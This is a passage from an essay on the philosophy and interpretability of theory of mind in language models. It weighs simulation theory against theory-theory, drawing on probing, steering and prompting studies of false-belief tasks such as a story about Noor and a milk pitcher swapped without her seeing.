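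One advantage of this view is that it posits only machinery the model needs anyway. It also makes a clear prediction about things that have no mind but can be out of date. Suppose a camera above the counter photographs the pitcher just before the swap and prints "oat milk" on the picture. After the swap, the picture is still labelled "oat milk". If the model only looks up links, the components that retrieve "oat" for Noor should also retrieve it for the photograph, and disabling them should disrupt both answers. Researchers have begun to use circuit tracing to make this comparison in language models.

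Saxe describes brain regions, including the temporo-parietal junctions, that become active when people read about a character's true or false beliefs but not when they read about out-of-date photographs. This suggests that the human brain has some machinery specific to beliefs, but we can't infer from this what training produces in a transformer.

Looking up links cannot answer the guest's question, because the story contains no link between Noor and nuts. A defender can add that the model retrieves "oat milk" and then uses its ordinary knowledge of oats, but this means it reasons from Noor's information as it would for itself, which is more or less what simulation theorists describe. Simulation theorists also needn't claim that the model has a concept of belief. Infants of 15 months look longer when an actor who didn't see a toy being moved reaches for the box it is now in, as if they expected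 her to reach for the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman and Lucy Jordan suggest that these infants only imagine the world from her perspective, without judging that she believes anything.

### A model without a viewpoint of its own

Simulation theorists assume that a simulator has its own viewpoint and leaves it to take up someone else's. Several researchers doubt that a language model has a viewpoint of its own. Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that because the writers of the training text contradict each other, training a model to predict all of them does little to push it toward a single set of beliefs. But training rewards inferring from the words so far what kind of person is writing, and what that person believes and wants, because this helps the model predict the next words.

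The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that exist under those laws. On this view, beliefs belong to the characters and not to the model. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, applies a similar idea to chatbots. It describes a game of twenty questions in which the assistant claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the assistant may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. The assistant has to sound like an honest player, who would choose one object at the start, but it does not have to choose one itself.

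In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, proposed the persona selection model. They think that a language model learns to play many characters as it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, when the assistant writes "I believe it is oat milk", the model is attributing a belief to a character, as it does with Noor. The difference between the beliefs the assistant states as its own and those attributed to someone else would then be a difference between two characters.

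The view is less convincing about world knowledge, which a model needs even to write a character who is believably wrong about oats. Truth probes also seem to find this knowledge when the assistant gives a wrong answer. A defender could say that these probes detect what a well-informed writer would say, which is still someone's viewpoint. That is hard to refute, because the truth differs from what such a writer would say only where well-informed writers are mistaken, and there the model has presumably learned their mistake.

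If the model has no privileged viewpoint, it should represent the assistant's beliefs and Noor's in the same way, and leaks should run in both directions. The viewpoint that takes up more of the text should leak more. This would explain why some errors look egocentric even though the model doesn't privilege its own viewpoint, since the narrator's version of events usually takes up most of a story. Later training might still have given the assistant's beliefs a special status, which role-play experiments can help detect.

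The word "simulation" has a different meaning here than in simulation theory. A computer that simulates a storm applies equations about air and water and has no storm of its own. In simulation theory, the simulator uses its own mind as a model of another. Herschbach makes a similar distinction for theories of motor control on which the brain contains "internal models" of things outside it. He argues that only some of these models involve the replication that simulation theorists have in mind. A language model could likewise be a simulator in janus's sense while producing everything Noor thinks from rules about minds. But AI researchers have also used the word in something close to the philosophers' sense. Barnden's *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* connects simulation theory with the "simulative reasoning" that AI researchers studied in work on beliefs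 and other attitudes.

### The threat of collapse

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a way of using a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on what he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble each other, but not bridges, in the relevant ways, so they can simulate someone else with their own reasoning instead of consulting a theory.

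Frank Jackson answered that a simulator must then assume that people are alike, which is a bit of psychological theory. But a process can depend on a fact without anyone assuming it. In the encyclopedia's example, salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and the process involves no knowledge of chemistry.

Heal found a more serious form of the threat in Gareth Evans and Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which Robins illustrates with reading aloud. Someone who pronounces "dancer" and "delusional" correctly might have learned each word separately, or might tacitly know a rule about the letter d. They know the rule if a single internal state is responsible for all the pronunciations. When someone uses their own reasoning to predict other people, each feature of that reasoning is responsible for a family of predictions, as with Heal's unhooked heart. By this standard,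 the simulator tacitly knows a theory of psychology, and the two views are no longer distinct.

Davies and Tony Stone replied in 2001 with an example that Robins sets out. Vincent wants to know what Yvonne will conclude from two of her beliefs:

1. Yvonne believes that A or B is true, and that B is false.
2. A or B is true, and B is false.
3. So A is true.
4. Yvonne believes that A is true.

Vincent gets from the first line to the second, and from the third to the fourth, by making a psychological assumption that Yvonne's mental life is roughly what his would be in her circumstances. He gets from the second line to the third by logic alone. Even if he knows the rule of logic tacitly, it is a rule about what follows from what, not about how people think.

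Robins disagrees, arguing that the middle of the simulation does contain psychology. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo, believes that she will go if it is sunny, and believes that it is sunny. To predict that she will go, Vincent has to keep track of which of these states are beliefs and which are desires, since someone who only *wants* it to be sunny might stay at home. Ravenscroft, in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, sees little risk of collapse when we simulate reasoning about what is true, but a very great risk when we simulate decisions, if decisions come from combining beliefs with desires, as Hume thought.

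For attributed beliefs, Ravenscroft's distinction seems enough to save simulation theory. Noor's step from "oat milk" to "no nuts" doesn't involve a desire. Robins would object that Vincent cares about sunny days only because he wants to know what Yvonne thinks, so whatever he represents must be her state of mind. But the purpose of a calculation doesn't determine its subject, since an accountant who works for a divorce lawyer still adds up sums of money.

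Bill Wringe accepts the collapse but argues that simulation would still be the deeper explanation, because it would show which tacit theory we have and why. Robins replies that any sufficiently specific theory would do the same. Either way, experimenters can use the account of tacit knowledge to test a language model by disabling one component and seeing which answers change together. If the beliefs the model attributes to Noor and every other character change but its own conclusions stay the same, the component carries something like a rule about minds. If conclusions about oats change no matter who draws them, the component carries information about oats.

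Heal worried that the brain might turn out to be "a great connectionist tangle", with nothing in it that clearly matches either the theory-theorists' description or the simulationists'. Transformers are connectionist systems, and disabling a component may well change a mixed set of answers that neither side would have predicted.

### Which kinds of reuse count

A transformer meets Hurley's condition for simulation, the reuse of a mechanism, far too easily. It applies the same layers to a story about Noor, a recipe and a tax form, and a head that copies names may work in all three. Finding a component that helps with both own and attributed beliefs is therefore not much of a discovery until we know what the component does. At least three kinds of reuse need separating:

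| What the model reuses | In Noor's story | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The heads that look up "almond" for the pitcher also look up "oat" for Noor | Compatible with every view |
| Stored knowledge | One record that oats are not nuts serves both the model's verdict and Noor's | Simulationists, the mixed account, and theory-theorists who allow a shared store |
| Inference | The same steps lead from "oat milk" to "safe", whoever believes it is oat milk | Simulationists and the mixed account |

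Only the last of these comes close to what simulation theorists claim. In *Simulation trouble*, Gallagher makes a related point about neurons that respond both when we act and when we watch someone else act. He denies that this is simulation, because the neurons don't pretend anything and nobody uses them as a model. A shared retrieval head isn't simulation either, for the same reasons. But a model that reasons from "the pitcher holds oat milk" while keeping the information that the pitcher holds almond milk is at least doing something that plays the part of pretence.

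A model can use its own knowledge to attribute a belief and still be applying a theory, which is easy to mistake for simulation. For example, it could use its knowledge of oats to reason only about Noor's beliefs: Noor knows what most people know about oats, and most people know that oats aren't nuts, so Noor will think the milk is safe. To distinguish theory from simulation here, an experimenter would have to find out whether the activations represent "no nuts" or only "Noor thinks there are no nuts", and which of them the answer depends on.

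Errors might help here too. Suppose a model has an odd bias in its own judgements, which it recognises as a mistake when a user points it out. If it reuses its own inference, it should attribute the same biased judgements to Noor. If it applies a theory of how people think, it should probably treat her as more rational than itself, since Saxe finds that people usually expect others to reason more logically than they do. The bias would have to be one that the training text doesn't describe, because otherwise the model could attribute it to Noor just from having read that people have it.

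## Whether own and attributed beliefs share an internal representation

To test whether a model represents a story character's beliefs the same way it represents its own, researchers first have to find the character's belief in the model's activations. Zhu and colleagues began this work in 2024 with two small chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether a statement about a BigToM story was true from the observer's perspective and the other to predict whether it was true from the protagonist's.

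### What the probes found

Many of Mistral's attention heads encode the observer's answer, which is the model's reading of the story and not its world knowledge. The best head predicts this answer with 98 percent accuracy on held-out data, and only heads in the earliest layers predict it poorly. Most heads predict the protagonist's answer no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeds 80 percent accuracy.

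That last figure is probably a little high. It comes from the best of Mistral-7B's roughly one thousand attention heads, and the top score on any single test set will be partly due to luck. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data, their best head averaged 78 percent.

A linear probe could come close to 78 percent without any representation of Noor's belief. If the activations held only the two separate facts behind her label, whether she saw the swap and whether the statement fits the pitcher, the probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 percent. Zhu and colleagues used 75 percent as their baseline, and the ten best heads all beat it by between one and a half and just over three points. A logistic probe would usually score well below 75 percent if the facts were separate, because when the four cases are equally common, its best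 fit gives both facts zero weight. So these heads probably combine the two facts to some extent, though not reliably.

Part of the gap between the observer and the protagonist may come from the prompt. The statement is about the pitcher, and the prompt labels it a belief without saying whose. Whether the statement is true is probably more useful for predicting what comes next than whether Noor would agree with it. Human readers might not consider her opinion either until asked about it.

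### Steering towards the character's answer

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the models answered questions about what the characters believed. They tried the direction for "true for the protagonist" and the reverse of the direction for "true for the observer". They also trained a third probe to predict both labels at once, by sorting each case into one of four classes, and took from it a joint direction for "true for the protagonist and false for the observer". For Mistral, the proportions of correct answers were:

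| Steering | True-belief version | False-belief version | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Protagonist direction added | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Observer direction subtracted | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Joint direction added | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding the protagonist direction did not help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the observer's answer may have outweighed it. Another possibility is that the direction marks a statement as true for Noor without indicating which milk the statement should name, so adding it would make both answers look better.

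Subtracting the observer direction raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.49, which fits simulation theory. If the model's own reading of the story leaks into the belief it attributes to Noor, weakening that reading should reduce the share of egocentric errors. But accuracy fell by 11 points on the true-belief version, where the observer's answer is correct. Some of the gain must therefore come from pushing Mistral away from answering with the pitcher's current contents, regardless of what Noor saw.

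Not all of it does, because the proportion of stories in which Mistral got both versions right also rose, from 0.31 to 0.41. Mistral seems to have had some information about what the characters saw, but the stronger answer had been masking it. This result fits simulation with poor quarantine and the rival views about equally well, since any system that holds two candidate answers will do better when someone weakens the wrong one. For example, a model that merely looks up which milk goes with Noor could still choose the most recent milk too often.

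The result also did not extend to every model and task. Subtracting the observer direction did not help DeepSeek, whose false-belief accuracy went from 0.47 to 0.46. DeepSeek was already near chance on these stories, so there may have been no strong egocentric answer to weaken. The subtraction also did not help Mistral predict what a character with a false belief would do, although Zhu and colleagues used directions from probes trained on that task. When Mistral had to infer a belief from a character's actions, the subtraction improved false-belief accuracy from 0.22 to 0.37 but reduced true-belief accuracy from 0.91 to 0.50.

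The joint direction had the largest effect on Mistral, but it may have little to do with belief. A four-way probe only has to recognise which of the four cases it has been given, and it can do that from two separate facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement matches what is now in the pitcher. In the case labelled "true for Noor and false for the observer", she missed the swap and the statement names the old milk. A direction for this case could represent those two facts without representing what Noor believes. Adding it would then be a bit like editing the story to emphasise that she missed the swap, which would also explain the loss in true-belief accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues traced which words the joint directions depend on, the most important included those about whether the character noticed the event, the event itself, and the character's wishes and first actions.

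In DeepSeek, the joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74, but the proportion of stories with both versions right rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, compared with 0.40 for a random direction. DeepSeek named the old state of things more often but did not get better at distinguishing when that was the correct answer.

The joint direction generalised, which favours a more interesting reading. Zhu and colleagues took it from a BigToM task and applied it to Mistral on ToMi, a benchmark whose stories are written in a very different style. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 64 to 71 percent, so the direction isn't specific to BigToM's phrasing. It also doesn't seem to disturb the model's world knowledge, since Mistral's scores on a broad exam of academic knowledge hardly changed.

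### Twelve more models and a fragile signal

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed twelve models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They used the same stories but read the residual stream instead of individual heads. Probes for the observer quickly approached 100 percent accuracy, and even the smallest model reached 95 percent. The protagonist's answer appeared only in the middle layers and became clearer in larger models. Probes for it reached about 80 percent accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 60 percent in Pythia-12B. Training a model for chat raised accuracy by as much as 29 points in smaller models but made little difference at 70 billion weights.

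Ninety-five percent is suspiciously high for a model with 70 million weights. The event in these stories always changes the object's state, so the statement describing the new state is always true for the observer. The new state is also often worse, as when a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, a florist's flowers wilt, or an oyster turns out to be empty. A probe could therefore do well without using the story, by learning that statements containing bad news tend to be true. This would help explain why the observer's answer is available in the first layers and the protagonist's isn't, since the bad news is true for the protagonist only half the time. It would also mean that subtracting the observer direction steers a model partly towards good news.

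Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls, but neither rules out that the probes rely on a shortcut in the data. They first shuffled the protagonist labels at random and trained new probes, which performed at chance. This shows that the original probes weren't just memorising their training examples, as large probes can. They then compressed the activations to a small number of dimensions before training and kept most of the accuracy, which suggests that the information takes up a small part of the residual stream. They conclude that the representations are structured and are not by-products of spurious correlations. The controls support the claim about structure better than the claim about spurious correlations, because shuffling the labels would reduce accuracy to chance whether the original probes relied on a shortcut or on real understanding in the model.

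They also varied the prompt. Adding ten random tokens before the statement made the protagonist's answer harder to decode, as did adding a second, irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story should have helped but didn't. The only change that improved accuracy was stating the protagonist's initial belief. Probes for the observer were barely affected by these changes and still reached about 95 percent accuracy with the irrelevant statement.

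The difference in robustness is weak evidence that a model computes the two beliefs differently, because simulation theorists also expect the attributed belief to be more fragile. To simulate Noor, the model has to work out which parts of the story she knows before it can reason from them, and it can fail at this extra step even when its ordinary reasoning works perfectly. The comparison is even less informative if the observer's probe is detecting bad news.

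Bortoletto and colleagues then steered the models with a different method. They took the average difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect statements after the same story, and added it to the residual stream while the model answered. Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 56 to 94 percent on false beliefs and from 84 to 97 percent on true ones, so the improvement did not come from favouring the original state. They interpret the direction as taking another agent's perspective, but it could equally be a direction for correct answers of any kind. They also found that steering improved accuracy on BigToM's control stories, in which the object doesn't change and nobody has a false belief, which supports this second reading.

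### Why separate directions don't imply separate machinery

Zhu and colleagues needed one probe for the observer's beliefs and another for the protagonist's. This doesn't show that the model keeps the two kinds of belief in different places and computes them separately. If the model did so, that would count against simulation theory.

Suppose the activation at the final token has only two numbers in it. The model has a process that compares a statement with the contents of a pitcher and gives 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. It runs this process on the real contents and writes the result into the first number. It then runs the *same* process on the contents as Noor last saw them and writes the result into the second. This is simulation of the purest kind, and it produces the following activations:

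| Story | Statement | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | (1, 1) |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | (−1, −1) |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | (1, −1) |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | (−1, 1) |

A probe for the observer has to read the first number, and a probe for Noor has to read the second. Their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are therefore perpendicular, even though one process computed both results.

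Now suppose that a second model never simulates anyone. It computes the first number as before, but gets the second from the rule that people who miss a change go on believing what they saw. The four activations are the same, so any probe will have the same direction and accuracy in both models, and no analysis of these activations could show which model simulates.

The directions must differ because of the experiment's design. In the false-belief rows, a statement is true for one party and false for the other, so a single direction could not predict both labels. The experiment needs those rows, so any model that passes the test will show separate directions, regardless of how it works internally.

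Measuring the angle between the two directions would not help much either. Researchers usually report its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Let $o$ and $p$ be the observer's and the protagonist's labels, each 1 or −1, and suppose a model writes them into the activation $x$ along directions that are fairly similar:

$$x = o\,(1,\ 0) + p\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

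The two directions have a cosine of 0.6. A probe for the observer works best if it ignores $p$, so it should settle on (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). For the same reason, the probe for the protagonist should settle on (0, 1). The cosine between the two probes is then −0.6. An experimenter who compared only the probes would wrongly conclude that the model represents the two beliefs in opposing directions, even though the directions it uses are fairly similar.

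Zhu and colleagues could decode both beliefs from some attention heads, but this doesn't establish shared machinery either. Attention heads combine information from many places, so two results that arrive at the same head may have come from quite different processes.

### Training on one belief and testing on the other

A better test uses separate texts for the model's own beliefs and the beliefs it attributes to others. One set describes only what a pitcher contains, with no characters who might be wrong about it. The other describes only what someone thinks a pitcher contains, without revealing whether they are right. Every text mentions both oat milk and almond milk, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which milk is mentioned. The experimenter trains a probe on the first set to tell which milk is in the pitcher, then tests it on the second set without retraining.

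This design doesn't force the directions to differ, because no text requires the model to represent two conflicting answers. So if the probe fails on the second set but one trained directly on that set succeeds, that would be evidence against a shared representation.

Researchers have run a version of this test on pain. Some brain regions are active both when we are in pain and when we see that someone else is, and simulation theorists have cited such overlaps as support for their view. Krishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, scanned people while they felt painful heat and while they looked at pictures of other people's injuries. They found one pattern of brain activity that predicted the intensity of felt pain and another that predicted the intensity of observed pain. Each pattern predicted its own kind of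 pain very well in new people, but performed at chance on the other kind. The participants felt and observed pain at different times, so the same pattern could have appeared in both conditions, but the patterns differed even within the overlapping regions.

The two probing studies of belief don't settle whether language models represent their own beliefs and the beliefs they attribute to others in the same way. Zhu and colleagues report how similar their directions are across tasks and datasets, but don't compare the observer's direction with the protagonist's. In their main results, Bortoletto and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two kinds of probe, but don't train a probe on one belief and test it on the other.

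*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a preprint by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), comes closer to answering this. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then had them complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual colour. Using distributed alignment search, they looked for a small set of directions in the model's activations that controls the answer. If the activation along these directions is replaced with that from a text with a different colour, the model should give that colour instead. They learned one such set on sentences about Anna's belief and tested it on sentences about reality. In models from three families, it worked 87 to 95 percent as well on reality as on belief, compared with 3 percent for random directions.

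These models seem to represent a colour in the same format regardless of who believes it is the colour. Some sharing is unavoidable near the end of a model, where every answer is converted into a word in the same way, but in one model Steele and colleagues found it at five depths from a quarter to three quarters of the way through. They call the shared part a "value slot". In another test, on one of the models, they trained a linear probe on the colour words, and it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly. From that probe alone, they might have concluded that the model stores beliefs and facts separately.

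The activations at the end of the question determine whose colour the model gives. The researchers found one set of directions there that makes the model answer from Anna's belief and another that makes it answer from reality. The two sets overlap little, with cosines of at most 0.28 between the best-aligned pairs. Transplanting the activation along one of these sets from a text about another object changed whose colour the model gave, but did not carry over the colour in that text. Removing the belief directions from one model reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero. This fits the simulation view well, since a model that reuses its own reasoning should represent the content of a belief in the same way whoever holds it, and record the holder separately.

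This also fits the other views. The text states both colours outright, so the model only has to look one of them up, and shared retrieval is compatible with every account of where attributed beliefs come from. Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that a model has to infer from what a character saw. In models without chat training, directions learned for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74 to 97 percent of their usual effect. But both kinds are attributed beliefs, so this test doesn't compare attributed beliefs with the model's own. The two sets of directions were also far from identical. Each had eight dimensions, of which about three were moderately aligned, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.59, and the rest were nearly perpendicular. Looking only at the angles would have led to badly underestimating how much the two sets had in common.

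The arrangement isn't specific to beliefs either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in a companion preprint, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested smaller models on objects that were one colour in reality and another in a painting, in a dream, yesterday or in someone's opinion. The simplest way to find a direction for each kind of context, subtracting the average activation for reality from the average for that context, gave considerably different directions for different kinds. But a set of directions learned to control the answer for one kind also controlled it for others. On a scale from 0 for random directions to 1 for the kind the set was trained on, its average effect on other kinds was between 0.71 and 0.89, depending on the model. The directions can therefore differ without the machinery being separate. The result also suggests that the models use a general means of keeping versions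 of the world apart for both Anna's belief and reality, which would also serve for contexts other than beliefs, such as the past.

None of these experiments includes a question like the one about the guest, where the model has to draw a conclusion from the belief. In the companion preprint, Steele and colleagues gave models the colour of an object and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They learned one set of directions that controls which colour the model reports and another that controls who gets the object. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the activation along the first set always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. In Falcon3-3B, it changed the recipient about half the time. No character in this test held a false belief, but a model's answers about Noor could separate in the same way. Even if the model kept her oat milk in the same slot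 as the real almond milk, changing the slot's contents might change its answer about which milk she thinks it is to almond, without changing its answer that she thinks the guest can drink it.

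## Whether models answer for others by taking their place

Simulation theorists predict that a model reasons from Noor's information as it would from its own. Showing that the model represents Noor's belief and its own in the same format would not settle whether it does. Several research groups have tested whether telling models to take a character's place improves their answers. One pair of researchers has looked for signs that models do this without being told to.

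### Deleting what the character missed

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, turned simulation theory into a prompting method called SimToM, which uses two separate prompts. In the first, they give the model a story and ask which events the character knows about. In the second, they give it only those events and ask the question. If the method works on Noor's story, the model leaves out the swap in the first step, and in the second reads a story in which nobody touches the oat milk.

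They tried several versions on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI. The table gives the model's percentage of correct answers to false-belief questions from BigToM and ToMi.

| Method | BigToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Story and question only | 41.0 | 67.3 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| SimToM | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| Both steps of SimToM in a single prompt | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| SimToM with three examples of correct filtering | 90.5 | 85.5 |
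| SimToM with people doing the filtering | 96.0 | 96.0 |

In the single-prompt version, the model has to list what the character knows, imagine being the character, and answer from those events alone. These instructions describe simulation fairly well, but the swap is still in the context window, and accuracy drops by about 20 points. Wilf and colleagues found that the model's mistakes were typically egocentric, so GPT-3.5 seems to have trouble with quarantine, which means keeping its own knowledge out of the simulation. SimToM avoids this problem by deleting the text that the model would otherwise have to ignore.

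When people filtered the stories, the model answered nearly every question correctly, so most of its errors must have come from deciding what the character knows. This fits the mixed account, in which working out what Noor missed is separate from reasoning with what is left. But that reasoning may be very easy here. Oat milk is the only milk in the filtered story, so even the system that counts words would get the answer.

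Questions about what a character will *do* are harder to answer that way. Jeon and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment in *PICTURE* and reported the two kinds of BigToM question separately. On false-belief stories, SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 69 to 78 percent for questions about beliefs, and from 13 to 63 percent for questions about actions. With two options, 13 percent is far worse than guessing, so the model must have regularly predicted that characters would act on information that only the reader had. When it read only what the character knew, its ordinary reasoning gave much better predictions, as we would expect from Heal's argument from economy.

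Filtering can also remove too much. In the same experiment, SimToM raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on BigToM's false-belief questions from 47 to 70 percent, but lowered it on true-belief questions from 60 to 44 percent. Some of the gain therefore came from deleting the change in the story whether or not the character saw it. GPT-3.5 had no such loss on BigToM, but its accuracy on ToMi's true-belief questions fell from 70 to 51 percent.

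Deletion also works only when the story contains more than the character knows. Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real-life stories, where the model often had to add information instead. When asked why someone's love interest hadn't answered a message, the model correctly inferred from a passing mention of studying that this person might have been busy with schoolwork. In another case it invented the premise for a character's whole perspective. Simulation theorists never claimed that pretend inputs are always a subset of what the simulator knows, so SimToM covers only part of what they have in mind.

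### Starting the answer in someone's shoes

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, leave the text as it is and write the first sentence of the model's answer themselves, a technique called prefilling. The model then continues from "Let's put ourselves in Noor's shoes", with Noor replaced by the name of the character the question is about. They tested this on conversations from the ToMATO benchmark and short narratives from ToMBench. Nothing is moved or swapped in these texts, and the questions cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs.

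For Llama-3-8B, the sentence raised average accuracy on ToMATO from 55 to 68 percent, and on ToMBench from 49 to 59. Much of this gain did not depend on taking another's place, because starting the answer with "Let's think step-by-step" already raised accuracy to 64 and 55 percent. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the sentence improved on the plain question by only about two points on each benchmark, but the step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy.

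Small changes to the sentence's position or wording had large effects. When the researchers put it at the end of the prompt instead of the start of the answer, Llama-3-8B did slightly worse on both benchmarks than with no such sentence. When they replaced the character's name with "others", its accuracy on ToMATO fell from 63 to 29 percent, and to 16 percent with a slightly different wording that also left out the name. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the model needs the name to guide its reasoning. That may be true, but each question has four options, so a model that merely mixed up perspectives should still get about 25 percent. At 16 percent, it was probably often failing to give a usable answer.

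They suggest that the sentence works by making the model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better explains the answer that follows. They had GPT-4o mini compare the reasoning that followed this sentence with the reasoning that followed the step-by-step sentence. Accuracy tended to rise most where GPT-4o mini preferred the first, and longer reasoning didn't consistently go with higher accuracy. This is evidence about the text the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model has taken anyone's place. In the training data, people who write about putting themselves in someone's shoes usually go on to describe that person's thoughts, and the model may simply continue in the same way.

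### Stating what the character does not know

A person who reads about Noor can't delete the swap from memory and has to hold it back, an ability psychologists call inhibitory control. Jeon and Lee use the Stroop test to explain how this differs from filtering the story. In the test, people see the word "blue" printed in red ink and have to say "red". Jeon and Lee argue that filtering is like reprinting the word to match the ink.

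In a preliminary experiment, they kept every event in the story but put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed. All the models they tested did much better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones. Their prompting method, PICTURE, has the model supply this information itself. They ask it what the character does and does not know, tell it to think step by step, and then have it extract an answer from its reasoning.

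Jeon and Lee report an average improvement of 7.3 percent on false-belief questions over existing prompting methods. On BigToM, GPT-3.5 scored 86 percent with PICTURE and 70 percent with SimToM. Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, scored 95 percent with PICTURE and 74 percent with SimToM. They also examined GPT-3.5's reasoning on 50 false-belief questions. With SimToM, it treated the character as knowing about an event they had missed in 18 percent of the questions, and as unaware of an event they knew about in 30 percent. With PICTURE, the rates were 2 and 6 percent.

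They attribute much of the difference to filtering, because it forces the model to give its output in a rigid form. When they added a filtering step after PICTURE's free reasoning, accuracy fell from 86 to 81 percent on BigToM and from 58 to 35 percent on FANToM, a benchmark of conversations in which someone leaves and comes back. But FANToM is a favourable test for PICTURE. In the example they print, the correct option is that the character "is unaware" of something, so a model that has just written down what the character doesn't know has nearly given the answer. A more elaborate method that uses extra tools to hide events scored 65 percent on FANToM, better than PICTURE, but did worse on BigToM. Stating what a character doesn't know therefore seems to work better than simple filtering, but not better than every method that hides events.

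A theory-theorist could cite this result as support, because the model seems to do best when it writes down premises about a mind, such as "Noor does not know about the swap." A defender of the mixed account would reply that these premises only set the inputs, and that the model may still use its own reasoning for the rest.

The wording of a successful prompt is weak evidence for either side. Jeon and Lee also replaced their instruction with misleading ones. When they told GPT-3.5 to "completely ignore" what the character thinks, it answered 77 percent of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly, compared with 58 percent when they remarked that it was a beautiful day. The model wasn't following the instruction. Mentioning the character's thoughts may have been enough to make it write about them.

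*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2025) divides theory-of-mind tasks into two steps: deciding whether and how to use theory of mind, and then making the correct inference. A researcher who tells a model to take Noor's place has already done the first step for it. Success under such instructions shows that the model can simulate, at least when someone lays out the steps, but it may use another method when unprompted.

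### An internal test

Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, looked for perspective-taking in models that had not been told to do it. They gave 200 false-belief stories from BigToM to two 80-layer chat models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and kept only the stories each model answered correctly (198 and 196, respectively). They reasoned that if a model simulates a character, its internal state while answering a question about that character should contain the state it would have in the character's situation.

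To find out what this second state looks like, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the stories in the second person. "Noor" becomes "you", and the answer options begin with "I believe". They also removed the two sentences about the swap and about Noor not seeing it. They rewrote the true-belief version in the same way but left nothing out, so in that one "you" see the coworker swap the milk. This gives three texts for each story:

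| Text | Correct answer | State at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Noor does not see the swap | oat | $x$ |
| "You" fill the pitcher, and the story stops there | oat | $y$ |
| "You" see the swap | almond | $z$ |

Each state is the residual stream at the last token after a given layer. For the rewritten texts, they averaged the states from both orders of the answer options, so that $y$ and $z$ would carry no information about whether the answer was "a" or "b".

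They then looked for a map from $x$ to $y$. They used ridge regression, which finds the matrix that best turns one set of vectors into another while keeping its entries small:

$$A = \underset{A}{\arg\min}\ \sum_i \lVert A x_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The first term is the distance between where the map sends each story's state and where that state should end up. The second penalizes large entries, with weight $\lambda$. Aoki and Kawahara fitted this map, which they call the *perspective projection*, on 80 percent of the stories.

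If the map is right, $Ax$ is the model's simulation of Noor. To test whether the model uses it, they edited $x$ in the remaining stories so that the simulated Noor would be someone who saw the swap:

$$\tilde{x} = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ \lVert A x' - z \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

The edited state $\tilde{x}$ should have an image under the map close to $z$ while staying close to the original $x$. A large $\alpha$ keeps the edit small. $\tilde{x}$ then replaces $x$ in the model, and the model finishes its answer, which should change from "oat" to "almond".

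(In the paper, the matrix multiplies the states from the right in the first equation and from the left in the second. This is probably just a slip in the notation. If the code had the same mistake, every edit would have used the wrong map.)

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a state has only two numbers. The first encodes the model's belief about what is in the pitcher, and the second encodes the belief it attributes to Noor. In both, 1 means oat and −1 means almond. When Noor misses the swap, the state is $x = (-1, 1)$. The second-person stories have no other character, so their second number is 0. The state is $y = (1, 0)$ for the story without the swap and $z = (-1, 0)$ for the one in which "you" see it.

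A map that takes Noor's place would copy the second number into the first and set the second to zero:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A x = (1, 0) = y$$

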